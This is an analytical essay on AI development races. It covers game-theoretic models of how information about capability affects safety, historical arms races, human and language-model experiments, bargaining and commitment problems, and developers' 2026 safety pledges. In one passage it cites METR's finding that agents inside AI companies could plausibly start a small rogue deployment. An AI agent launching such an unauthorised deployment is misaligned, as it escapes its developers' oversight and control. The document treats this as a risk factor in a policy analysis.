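The risk of disaster is simple to calculate when the better performer always wins. Suppose first that neither developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. A developer that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. An extra win is worth ηs, the difference between winning safely and an equally careful rival doing so. But the cut makes disaster more likely by ε in the half of cases where the developer would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2η). If that figure is above 1, both developers choose full safety.

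Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that it was close to the truth to say developers did not know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That description fits less well for companies that now plan their models around forecasts of what more computing power will bring.

Now suppose that each developer knows its own capability but not its rival's. More capable developers can choose more safety and still compete, so we can try the rule s = ax for some constant a. Performance is then (1 − a)x, and a developer with capability x wins with probability x/μ. If it cuts its safety by ε, it also beats rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − a) above its own. This raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − a)μ), and each extra win adds ηax to its payoff. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε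 times x/μ, the chance that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when a = 1/(1 + η), so each developer's safety is x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1.

A disaster can then happen only if both capabilities are below 1 + η. When μ is at least 1 + η, the probability of this is (1 + η)²/μ². In these cases, the stronger developer has on average two thirds of the capability it needs for full safety, so the average risk is one third. The overall risk is therefore (1 + η)²/(3μ²).

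Finally, suppose everyone knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The developer behind can overtake a leader with safety s only by reducing its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then gets s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − η)s from losing. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/η before its rival gains by overtaking, and can be fully safe if the gap is at least η. If both capabilities are drawn uniformly from 0 to μ, a gap of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². The risk is 1 − Δ/η for gaps below η and zero for larger gaps, so the average risk is η/μ − η²/(3μ²).

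With μ = 3 and η = 0.9, 27% of races end in disaster if capabilities are public and 13% if they are private. If neither developer knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk.

| Setting | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3, η = 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| μ = 3, η = 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| μ = 1.5, η = 0.2 | 0% | 21% | 13% |
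| μ = 0.5, η = 0.9 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| μ = 3, η = 0.9, five developers | 33% | 46% | 51% |

Making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk of disaster. For an example where it lowers the risk, suppose η = 0.9 and the two capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. If the leader doesn't know about its advantage, it chooses a safety of 0.63 because its rival might be just as capable, and the chance of disaster is 37%. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that its lead of 1.0 is greater than η, so it takes every precaution and there is no risk.

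But suppose the capabilities are 2.5 and 2.4. If neither developer knows the other's capability, each thinks it is probably ahead and chooses full safety. Once they learn how close they are, the leader's safety falls to 0.11, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 89%.

The average depends on how often each situation comes up. When capabilities are private, the race is dangerous only if both developers are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ² as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous if the two developers are close, at any level, and the chance of that falls only roughly as 1/μ. So secrecy is safer when capabilities vary a lot.

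Comparing the two formulas shows that public information is riskier when μ exceeds ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η). The published article has (1 + η)³ instead of (1 + η)², as does the copy that Emery-Xu and colleagues dated August 2023. The cube appears to be a mistake. At η = 0.9 it would put the threshold at 2.84, which would make private information riskier at μ = 2, but the risks there are 30% with private information and 38% with public. With the square, once μ is at least 1 + η, public information is riskier at any enmity above about 0.62. At lower enmity, private information is riskier over a range of μ, as in the third row of the table.

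When μ is as low as 0.5, the race is so dangerous that information barely matters. Adding competitors usually raises the risk, except when capabilities are private and vary widely, because a race with many entrants is unlikely to have a weak winner. At μ = 10 and η = 0.9, moving from two developers to five cuts the risk from 1.2% to 0.3%.

### When luck also decides the race

Real developers can't be sure that a slightly better performance will win, and this changes how much they gain by cutting safety. If two developers are equally capable and know it, cutting safety by ε raises a developer's chance of winning by mε/4. An extra win is worth ηs, and the loss from the cut is ε/2. Safety is therefore 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, the developers take every precaution when m is below about 2.2, but less than a quarter of them when m is 10.

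Solving the same equations for two developers that are one unit apart gives a very different pattern.

| Decisiveness (η = 0.9, both capabilities public) | Disaster risk, equal rivals | Disaster risk, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 5% |
| m = 5 | 56% | 10% |
| m = 10 | 78% | 9% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% |

As the race becomes more decisive, it becomes much more dangerous between equal rivals but stays fairly safe between rivals far apart in capability. The danger in the unequal race comes almost entirely from the developer that is behind, which cuts corners and occasionally wins by luck. At m = 2, the unequal race is riskier than the equal one.

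Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged over all possible pairs by computer. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer than private when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above it. As m falls, rivals who know they are close in capability soon see that cutting corners gains them little, and they become more careful. A weak developer that doesn't know its rival's capability adjusts more slowly. If m is close to zero, nobody takes any risk, whether information is public or private.

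At those values of μ and η, the formulas for perfect decisiveness give almost exactly the same risk, about 49%, for public and private information. The extra risk from public information must therefore grow after m passes 6 and then shrink to almost nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the risk with public information declines slightly once m is above 20. At μ = 3, the extra risk would remain however decisive the race became.

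They also prove that the race is never riskier when no developer knows any capability, even its own, than when each knows only its own. Under perfect decisiveness, this is easy to confirm from the formulas. But developers can hardly avoid knowing how capable their own models are, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

Nobody has measured m, μ or η for AI developers. The delay that full safety causes matters as much as the size of the lead. Google had an apparent lead of about 11 weeks when it released Gemini 3 Pro. If full safety delays a developer by 12 weeks, the gap is about 0.92 in the model's units, and at η = 0.9 the leader can be fully safe. If full safety takes a year, the gap is only 0.21, and in a perfectly decisive race the chance of disaster is about 76%. Google's real lead was smaller, so in this model accurate information about OpenAI would have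 given Google a reason to be less careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early on, while progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages, when a small lead is likely to win. They also warn against hype, because developers that wrongly believe progress is rapid and certain will treat the race as more decisive than it is and cut safety for very little gain.

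In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. METR's finding that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment suggests that a loser's system could do harm too. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting overall safety depend on both developers. Each developer then bears less of the danger it creates, so it is less careful. With μ = 1.44, η = 0.9, perfect decisiveness and no information, giving the two developers equal influence over safety raises the risk from 20% to 56%.

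### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one case for each combination of information and gap.

| Case | Information | Gap with the leader | Risk the lagging side took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| Space race after Sputnik | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |
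| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

Soviet leaders exaggerated their capabilities during the missile race. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Americans thought they were behind and built as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

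The Soviet Union demonstrated a real capability when it launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme, which had suffered delays. After Sputnik he did, and the United States launched its first satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without testing one publicly, and its rivals did not start programmes of their own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil knew how far behind they were and chose not to try to build weapons, although they could have.

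These cases fit the model, but they test it only weakly. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and with only one case for each of the four combinations, there are no others to check the pattern against. The ICBM race and the space race also involved the same two countries in the same years. A version of the Soviet ICBM carried Sputnik into orbit, so the launch was public evidence about missiles as well as satellites. It is hard to see why one race should count as having private information and a large gap, and the other as having public information and a small gap.

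The other two classifications are debatable too. South Africa's most powerful opponents were the superpowers, which were decades ahead of it, so it is strange to call the gap "small". States that joined the treaty received civilian nuclear technology and risked severe retaliation if they cheated, which may explain their restraint better than knowledge of the gap does. The article also attributes North Korea's decision to build a bomb to high enmity, but it doesn't measure enmity separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

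The outcomes also match the model only loosely. In the model, s is the chance that the winning technology works without a disaster, whereas the danger of building 1,000 missiles was mainly that someone might fire them.

The Manhattan Project is closer to what the model describes. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. The scientists showed that this was improbable, though some remained worried until after the first test. One reason for the hurry was that nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. This suggests that better information would have made the race safer. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the project didn't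 slow down and kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war and was no longer a rival.

The same project illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would finish. Spending then rose sharply, to 0.4% of US GDP by 1944, and safety received less attention. The model predicts that greater certainty has this effect. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised the urgency at any level of decisiveness.

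### People racing in an experiment

Researchers can hold the rules of a race fixed in a laboratory experiment, but not in historical cases. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed data from 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on it had a 20% chance of ending. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

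Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. A player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

The researchers registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their results on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions.

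| What had changed by the previous round | Effect on the odds of choosing Unsafe | With first-round choice taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe instead of Safe | × 1.90 (p = 0.001) | × 1.84 (p = 0.002) |
| The player was one step further behind | × 1.27 (p = 0.113) | × 1.34 (p = 0.048) |

The figures in the table are for players whose own last choice was Safe. If such a player would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, seeing an evenly placed rival choose Unsafe raises that to about 65%. Being one step behind a rival who also played Safe raises it to between 56% and 57%. The effect of the rival's behaviour is larger and much better supported than the effect of falling behind, which is statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses.

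The effect of being ahead also seems to depend on the player's last choice. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead.

The rules explain the behaviour of players who fell behind more simply than fear does. A player who was sure to lose had no reason to play Safe, because it faced no chance of a setback and earned more by choosing Unsafe. A real developer that is far behind can still suffer from a disaster, whoever causes it. The 10% treatment is also barely a dilemma. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61. With a maximum risk of 60%, two who always chose Unsafe would expect only about 27.

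The experiment also can't show whether information makes a race safer, because every player could see the rival's progress, earnings and last move. Testing the theory would require hiding this information from some pairs and comparing the results. The experiment does suggest that people copy recklessness when they see it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer learns its rival's capability and infers from it how careful the rival will be. If people also react directly to how careful the rival has been, publishing safety practices may matter as much as publishing benchmark scores.

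### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races with three, four and five players. The models saw the state of the race before each round and chose their moves simultaneously.

Before interpreting the moves, the researchers asked the models 41 questions about the rules, the current state and the payoffs to check whether they understood the game. Models that recited the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the race or calculating the expected payoff. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or relabeling the two choices, could change how they played, although the game was the same.

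The models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe about equally often overall but responded quite differently to risk, to their rival's last move and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. The results are therefore poor evidence of how companies behave. They are also a reason not to use simulated developers to settle the question, because if relabelling the buttons changes the outcome of a simulated race, that outcome may depend more on the prompt than on information or enmity.

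### How many firms, and with what resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines the choice between speed and safety but focuses on market structure. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total resources across more firms shifts the industry as a whole towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

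They also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes a catastrophe more likely on one side of the critical size and less likely on the other.

A market above that size looks like a pure standoff, since the firms are spending money to reach something they expect to hurt them. A demonstration of capability that discourages a weak competitor may do more good there by removing that firm from the race than by informing the firms that remain.

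### What a single round of choices leaves out

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, developers learn each other's capabilities once, choose their safety once, and then one of them wins. Real developers learn something new every few weeks, and one that finds itself far behind can raise money or hire researchers to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which the race unfolds over time. In that model, a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high, presumably because the developer behind becomes desperate. If so, learning that a bitter rival is far ahead may not make a developer more cautious.

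Decisiveness can also change during a race, and developers may disagree about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a developer might cut safety just because it believes its rival considers the race decisive.

The developers in these models also don't choose what to reveal. Suppose a rule made both capabilities public in a perfectly decisive race between two developers, with μ = 3 and η = 0.9. A strong developer with a capability of 2.5 would oppose the rule. It can expect a payoff of 0.85 if capabilities stay private but only 0.69 if they become public, because its rival may turn out to be close. A weak developer with a capability of 0.5 can expect about 0.11 either way. In the earlier example of the firm for sale, the owners of the best firms wanted to disclose because they only had to impress a buyer, whereas a strong developer risks provoking a competitor.

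The most important omission is probably bargaining, since information that makes a race more dangerous may also make an agreement more attractive. In the example with μ = 3, each developer's average payoff is 0.48 with private information, 0.40 with public information and 0.55 if both could be bound to full safety. Developers therefore gain about twice as much from an enforceable safety agreement when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that developers might keep their knowledge to themselves when capability or enmity is high, but added that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need.

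*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the original model. Developers promise in advance that whoever wins will give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. This has the same effect as lowering enmity, because losing matters less when the winner keeps less and the loser values some of what the money pays for.

Suppose both developers make a binding promise to give away half the prize if they win, and both value donated money at 60% of what it would be worth to the winner. This lowers their effective enmity from 0.9 to 0.56. With public information and μ = 3, the risk of disaster drops from 27% to 18%, and each developer's average payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.47.

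Bova and colleagues also found that firms rarely want to withdraw from such a promise when they learn each other's capabilities, and that this knowledge often makes more versions of the clause acceptable. But that result concerns developers that are still racing. Once one of them has won, keeping the promise only costs it money, and Bova and colleagues note that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to enforce the promise.

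## Why knowing who is ahead may not produce a deal

A developer that wins the race may break its promise to share the windfall even if its rivals knew its capability all along, because it no longer needs their cooperation. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* explains how the prospect of such a shift in power can make a bargain fail long before the shift happens.

In his model, two states divide a set of benefits in each of many periods and cannot commit to future divisions. Either can start a war, which destroys part of the benefits but settles who gets the rest. If one state is about to become much stronger, the other may attack while it still has the advantage, because nothing the rising state can give up now would make up for what it could take later. This can happen even though each state knows how strong the other is and will be.

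### A leader that is asked to slow down

Suppose the market for AI is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If the leader and the follower race now, the winner takes both years' markets. The leader wins with probability 0.7, and racing lowers each developer's payoff by 0.1. The leader's expected payoff is therefore 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the follower's is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Suppose the leader agrees to slow down and the follower uses the year to catch up. The leader's chance of winning a race next year falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − s. The follower can let the leader have all of this year's market, but next year it has to offer only what the leader could get by racing then, which is 0.7 − s − 0.1.

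| | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of this year's market | 1 | 1 |
| Leader's share of next year's market | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leader's total if it slows down | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Leader's total if it races now | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| What the leader does | Slows down | Races |

In general, the deal fails when p + s is greater than 1, where p is the leader's chance of winning today. If p is 0.7, for example, the leader refuses to slow down when s is above 0.3.

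At s = 0.4, both developers would do better than by racing if the follower could bind itself to leave the leader 0.35 next year. The leader would get 1.35 in total and the follower 0.65. But next year the leader could get only 0.2 by racing, so the follower would have no reason to leave it more, whatever it had promised. The leader foresees this and races now.

These figures assume that the follower sets next year's terms. If the leader set them, it could keep 0.8 − s, and the deal would fail only if s were above 0.5. Above 0.5, the deal fails however bargaining power is divided. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining must break down when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows, in one period, by more than fighting would destroy. Here a race destroys 0.2, and the amount the follower could secure by racing goes from 0.5 this year to 0.2 + s next year, so the threshold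 is again s = 0.5.

*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) points out that this condition is easier to meet when the rising side starts out weak. In the example where the follower sets next year's terms, a leader with an even chance of winning refuses to slow down only if s is above 0.5, but a leader with a 90% chance refuses if s is above 0.1. A benchmark result that proves the leader's dominance could therefore make the leader less willing to stop. But a follower that is far behind may gain little during a pause, which would keep s small.

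A two-year example may understate how hard it is to compensate the leader, because one year's market does little to make up for a permanent loss of position when the prize lasts for many years. In Powell's version with an endless series of pies and very patient states, if war destroys a tenth of the value, a permanent shift of just over 11 percentage points in the odds of winning is enough to cause war. The shift also has to be sudden, so four shifts of ten points, one in each period, would not meet the condition.

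For AI developers, the size of s depends on the kind of limit they agree on. If every developer stops for three months, the leader resumes with roughly the same lead, minus whatever the others gained by studying its released models. If the limit is a ceiling on capability, the leader waits at the ceiling while the follower catches up.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that a well-designed limit would give up little strategic advantage by slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. He is more worried about slowing down without China. Berkowitz reports his warning that Chinese developers would overtake American companies if the Americans gave up more time than their lead.

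Amodei estimates that American companies' lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, American companies cannot gain that much time without either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead. He favours restrictions on chip exports to lengthen the lead.

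For Powell's mechanism to matter for AI, developers must also believe that whoever wins the present race will stay ahead. In his model, a war decides who gets the later pies. But a developer that races this year may find its rival just as close behind next year, and would then have gained nothing lasting by refusing to slow down.

### A laggard that fears a growing lead

Many developers do believe this, because they expect a leader whose AI systems do its research to keep pulling further ahead. In that case the leader is the rising side, and the follower has to decide whether to race while it still has a chance.

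In the two-year example, the leader could always offer the follower enough to prevent a race, because this year's market is worth twice what the follower expects from racing. The leader may not be able to do this when the prize lasts longer. Suppose there are ten yearly markets, each worth 1, and a race lowers each developer's payoff by 0.5. With a 30% chance of winning, the follower expects 2.5 from racing now. If it settles instead and the leader's systems keep improving, its chance of winning falls to 5% after a year. The leader can give it the whole first year's market. After that, the leader would expect 8.05 from racing for the remaining nine markets, so it will never leave the follower more than 0.95. The follower therefore gets at most 1.95 from settling, which is less than 2.5, so it races now even though it will probably lose.

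A limit that held back the leader's self-improving systems would remove this fear. But the follower has reason to worry if the leader can evade the limit or end it at will. China's *Global Times* showed this kind of suspicion when it described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

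Chip controls make the leader more willing to slow down, because the laggard can gain less during a pause. But they also worsen the laggard's prospects under any settlement, which gives it more reason to hurry. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes the case where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not.

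Between states, an expected shift in power can lead to a preventive attack, and so can the cost of deterring a rival indefinitely. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, Eisenhower thought, his government would have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. Powell treats this cost as a separate mechanism because it could lead to war even if deterrence worked. A government that expected a rival's AI to bring lasting dominance might have both reasons to sabotage the rival's data centres while it still could.

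Keeping a truce also costs money, because each developer would need to hold researchers and chips in reserve in case the other broke the agreement. In the two-year example, a race destroys 0.2 in total. If these reserves cost each developer more than 0.05 a year, the truce costs the two of them more than the race would, and no deal would leave both better off than racing.

The people who sign a deal may also lose their jobs over it. Powell models a governing faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. Suppose a company would win a race with probability 0.7, the race would destroy a tenth of the prize, and the company's executives would have a 90% chance of keeping their posts after a victory. If dismissed executives get nothing, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.57 of the prize, to them. The rival would concede at most 0.73 of the prize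 in a settlement. The executives therefore settle only if they think they have at least a 78% chance of keeping their posts afterward. The real figure might be lower if their investors paid for a chance at dominance.

### When better information starts the race

In the earlier example of developers A and B, three wins by B persuaded A to ask for less, and the standoff ended. In that example, however, A could trust B to keep to the terms. Scott Wolford, Dan Reiter and Clifford Carrubba (2011) modeled war with both private information and shifting power. They found that fighting can resolve a state's uncertainty and still prolong the conflict, because the state may learn that its opponent will soon be too strong to tolerate.

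The two-year example can produce the same result. Suppose the leader doesn't know whether the follower would gain 0.2 or 0.4 in winning probability during a slowdown. If the leader thinks there is a 30% chance of the larger gain, slowing down is worth 1.34 on average and racing is worth 1.3, so it prefers to slow down. The follower then releases a surprisingly good model built with few chips. The leader now puts the chance of the larger gain at 60%, which lowers the value of slowing down to 1.28, so it races, even though the demonstration was accurate and the leader interpreted it correctly. Amodei's call for tighter chip controls after DeepSeek released R1 followed a similar logic.

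A fast-growing follower therefore has a reason to look slow until the leader has stopped. Debs and Monteiro apply their model of hidden arms build-ups to the 2003 Iraq war. The United States could not rule out that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, so it attacked, and then found no active programme. Similarly, a leader that cannot tell whether a follower is secretly catching up may keep racing even if the follower has kept its side of the bargain.

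A weak developer has its own reason to fear what others learn about it. If it accepts modest terms, it shows that it is weak, and its opponent can then ask for more in the next round. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose A and B divide the market twice, and A can't commit in advance to the second division. As before, A is 70% sure that B is weak and demands 0.9. If a weak B always accepted, A would take a refusal to mean that B was strong and would leave B 0.4 in the second round. A weak B would then gain by refusing too.

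In equilibrium, a weak B refuses two times out of seven. A refusal then leaves A 40% sure that B is weak, which is just enough for it to demand 0.9 again. The chance of a race in the first round rises from 30% to 50%, because some weak developers now race to avoid showing that they are weak. (This leaves aside whatever A learns from the result of the race itself.)

Debs doubts that broken promises of this kind explain much conflict. In his model, the side that receives the offers expects larger demands later, so it holds out for better terms at the start and sometimes gets them. For example, if A is only 50% sure that B is weak, a weak B would refuse a demand for 0.9 two times out of three. A then does better to demand 0.6 in the first round. Both kinds of B accept that demand, so nobody races in that round.

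Debs also reports that in a longer game by Fearon and Jin (2021), unreliable promises cause war when the uncertainty is about capability, but not when it is about resolve. If this carries over to AI, disclosure is most awkward for the developers with the most to disclose. A company that lets outsiders measure its internal models and turns out to be behind may get a deal this year but worse terms next year.

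### Pacts that enforce themselves

Unlike Powell's states, two American companies can go to court. A law or a binding contract could hold a follower to its promise of 0.35 next year, which would remove the commitment problem in the example. This is harder when the agreement itself might be illegal. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree with each other. Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News. American and Chinese developers have no common court to enforce an agreement between them.

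A pact that no court can enforce has to give each side a continuing reason to comply. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

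The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but they argue that this would fail. Suppose the laggard accepts a yearly payment and stops its research, which lowers its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.05. Racing for next year's market would then cost it 0.1 and bring in only 0.05 on average. Its threat to resume racing is no longer credible, so the leader stops paying. A single large payment in advance would fail because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

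Sharing technology keeps the laggard's threat to race credible. If the leader shares enough to hold the laggard's chance of winning at 0.3, the laggard could still get 0.2 by racing next year, so the leader has a reason to go on sharing. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's research and mistakes.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, developers can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind can't threaten the leader. One that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to stay out of the race. Accurate information about the gap would help developers recognise when this kind of pact is possible, but it would also show some of them that they can't reach one.

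The model allows for imperfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can usually hide a discovery from the laggard only by keeping it out of its products and giving up the profits. This argument is less reassuring than it was in 2022, because a developer can now benefit from an unreleased model by using it for its own research, as METR found large AI companies doing.

Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to civilian nuclear assistance and to the protection that some countries get from nuclear-armed allies. Critics of the treaty say that civilian assistance has also spread weapons technology. That objection seems stronger for AI, because a model that writes better code is as useful for building the next model as for building ordinary business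 software.

Libya's experience suggests why a laggard would want to keep its threat. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2011 NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him. Debs writes that Kim Jong Un had reasons to be sceptical when the American national security adviser John Bolton recommended the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018.

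### What the companies have promised

Some developers have made their own restraint depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Rodriguez cites the clause as evidence that competitive pressure now affects the companies' own rules.

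Anthropic rewrote its equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival does, while Anthropic's depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. OpenAI's could in principle discourage a rival from cutting corners, because the rival would lose part of its advantage once OpenAI followed. Under Anthropic's, if a rival catches up, Anthropic is released from any expectation that it will pause, even if the rival has behaved impeccably. This is close to what we would expect from Powell's mechanism when a developer can't trust others to leave it in a good position afterwards.

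Several statements in favour of slowing down appeared in the months after September 2026. A company would lose much more by going back on some of them than on others.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or action | What would make reversing it costly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorse a slower pace | Embarrassment, but they named no speed or date |
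| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Outsiders would notice if it later expelled them |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Nothing, since it made no promise about the next time |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | The government's displeasure, but no legal penalty |
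| 30 November | Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model from November to January | Legal risk if it misled investors, but none for changing its plans |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence and promises to publish a measure of its own progress | Outsiders would notice missing figures, but the limits bind nobody |

The agreement of 12 September took nine hours, and those who joined it did not have to give anything up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared, followed by Altman at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added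 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would leave the race as fast as before and give rivals less to observe.

The White House accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord gave the companies a common text, but the government could not take a signatory to court for ignoring it.

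Developers kept releasing new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* lists Claude Opus 5.5, released ten days after Amodei's essay, and two more Anthropic models released on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A rival watching these releases would have seen no slowdown. The releases don't prove that the leaders were insincere, because the developers had probably trained most of these models before September.

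Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI. His company, Anthropic, made the most concrete of the promises when it postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

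WPXI reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so Anthropic may lose as much progress in six weeks now as it would have lost in twelve weeks then. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in Amodei's essay that says this work will make up for part of the delay.

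Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pre-training or will see the new one. But the same article gives a reason to believe that the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pre-training of a new model by more than a month. A company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks being sued, which discourages Anthropic from inventing a delay. Anthropic can still end the delay whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough.

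Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it. The rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. An employee or an embedded evaluator might notice a violation, but a rival would not.

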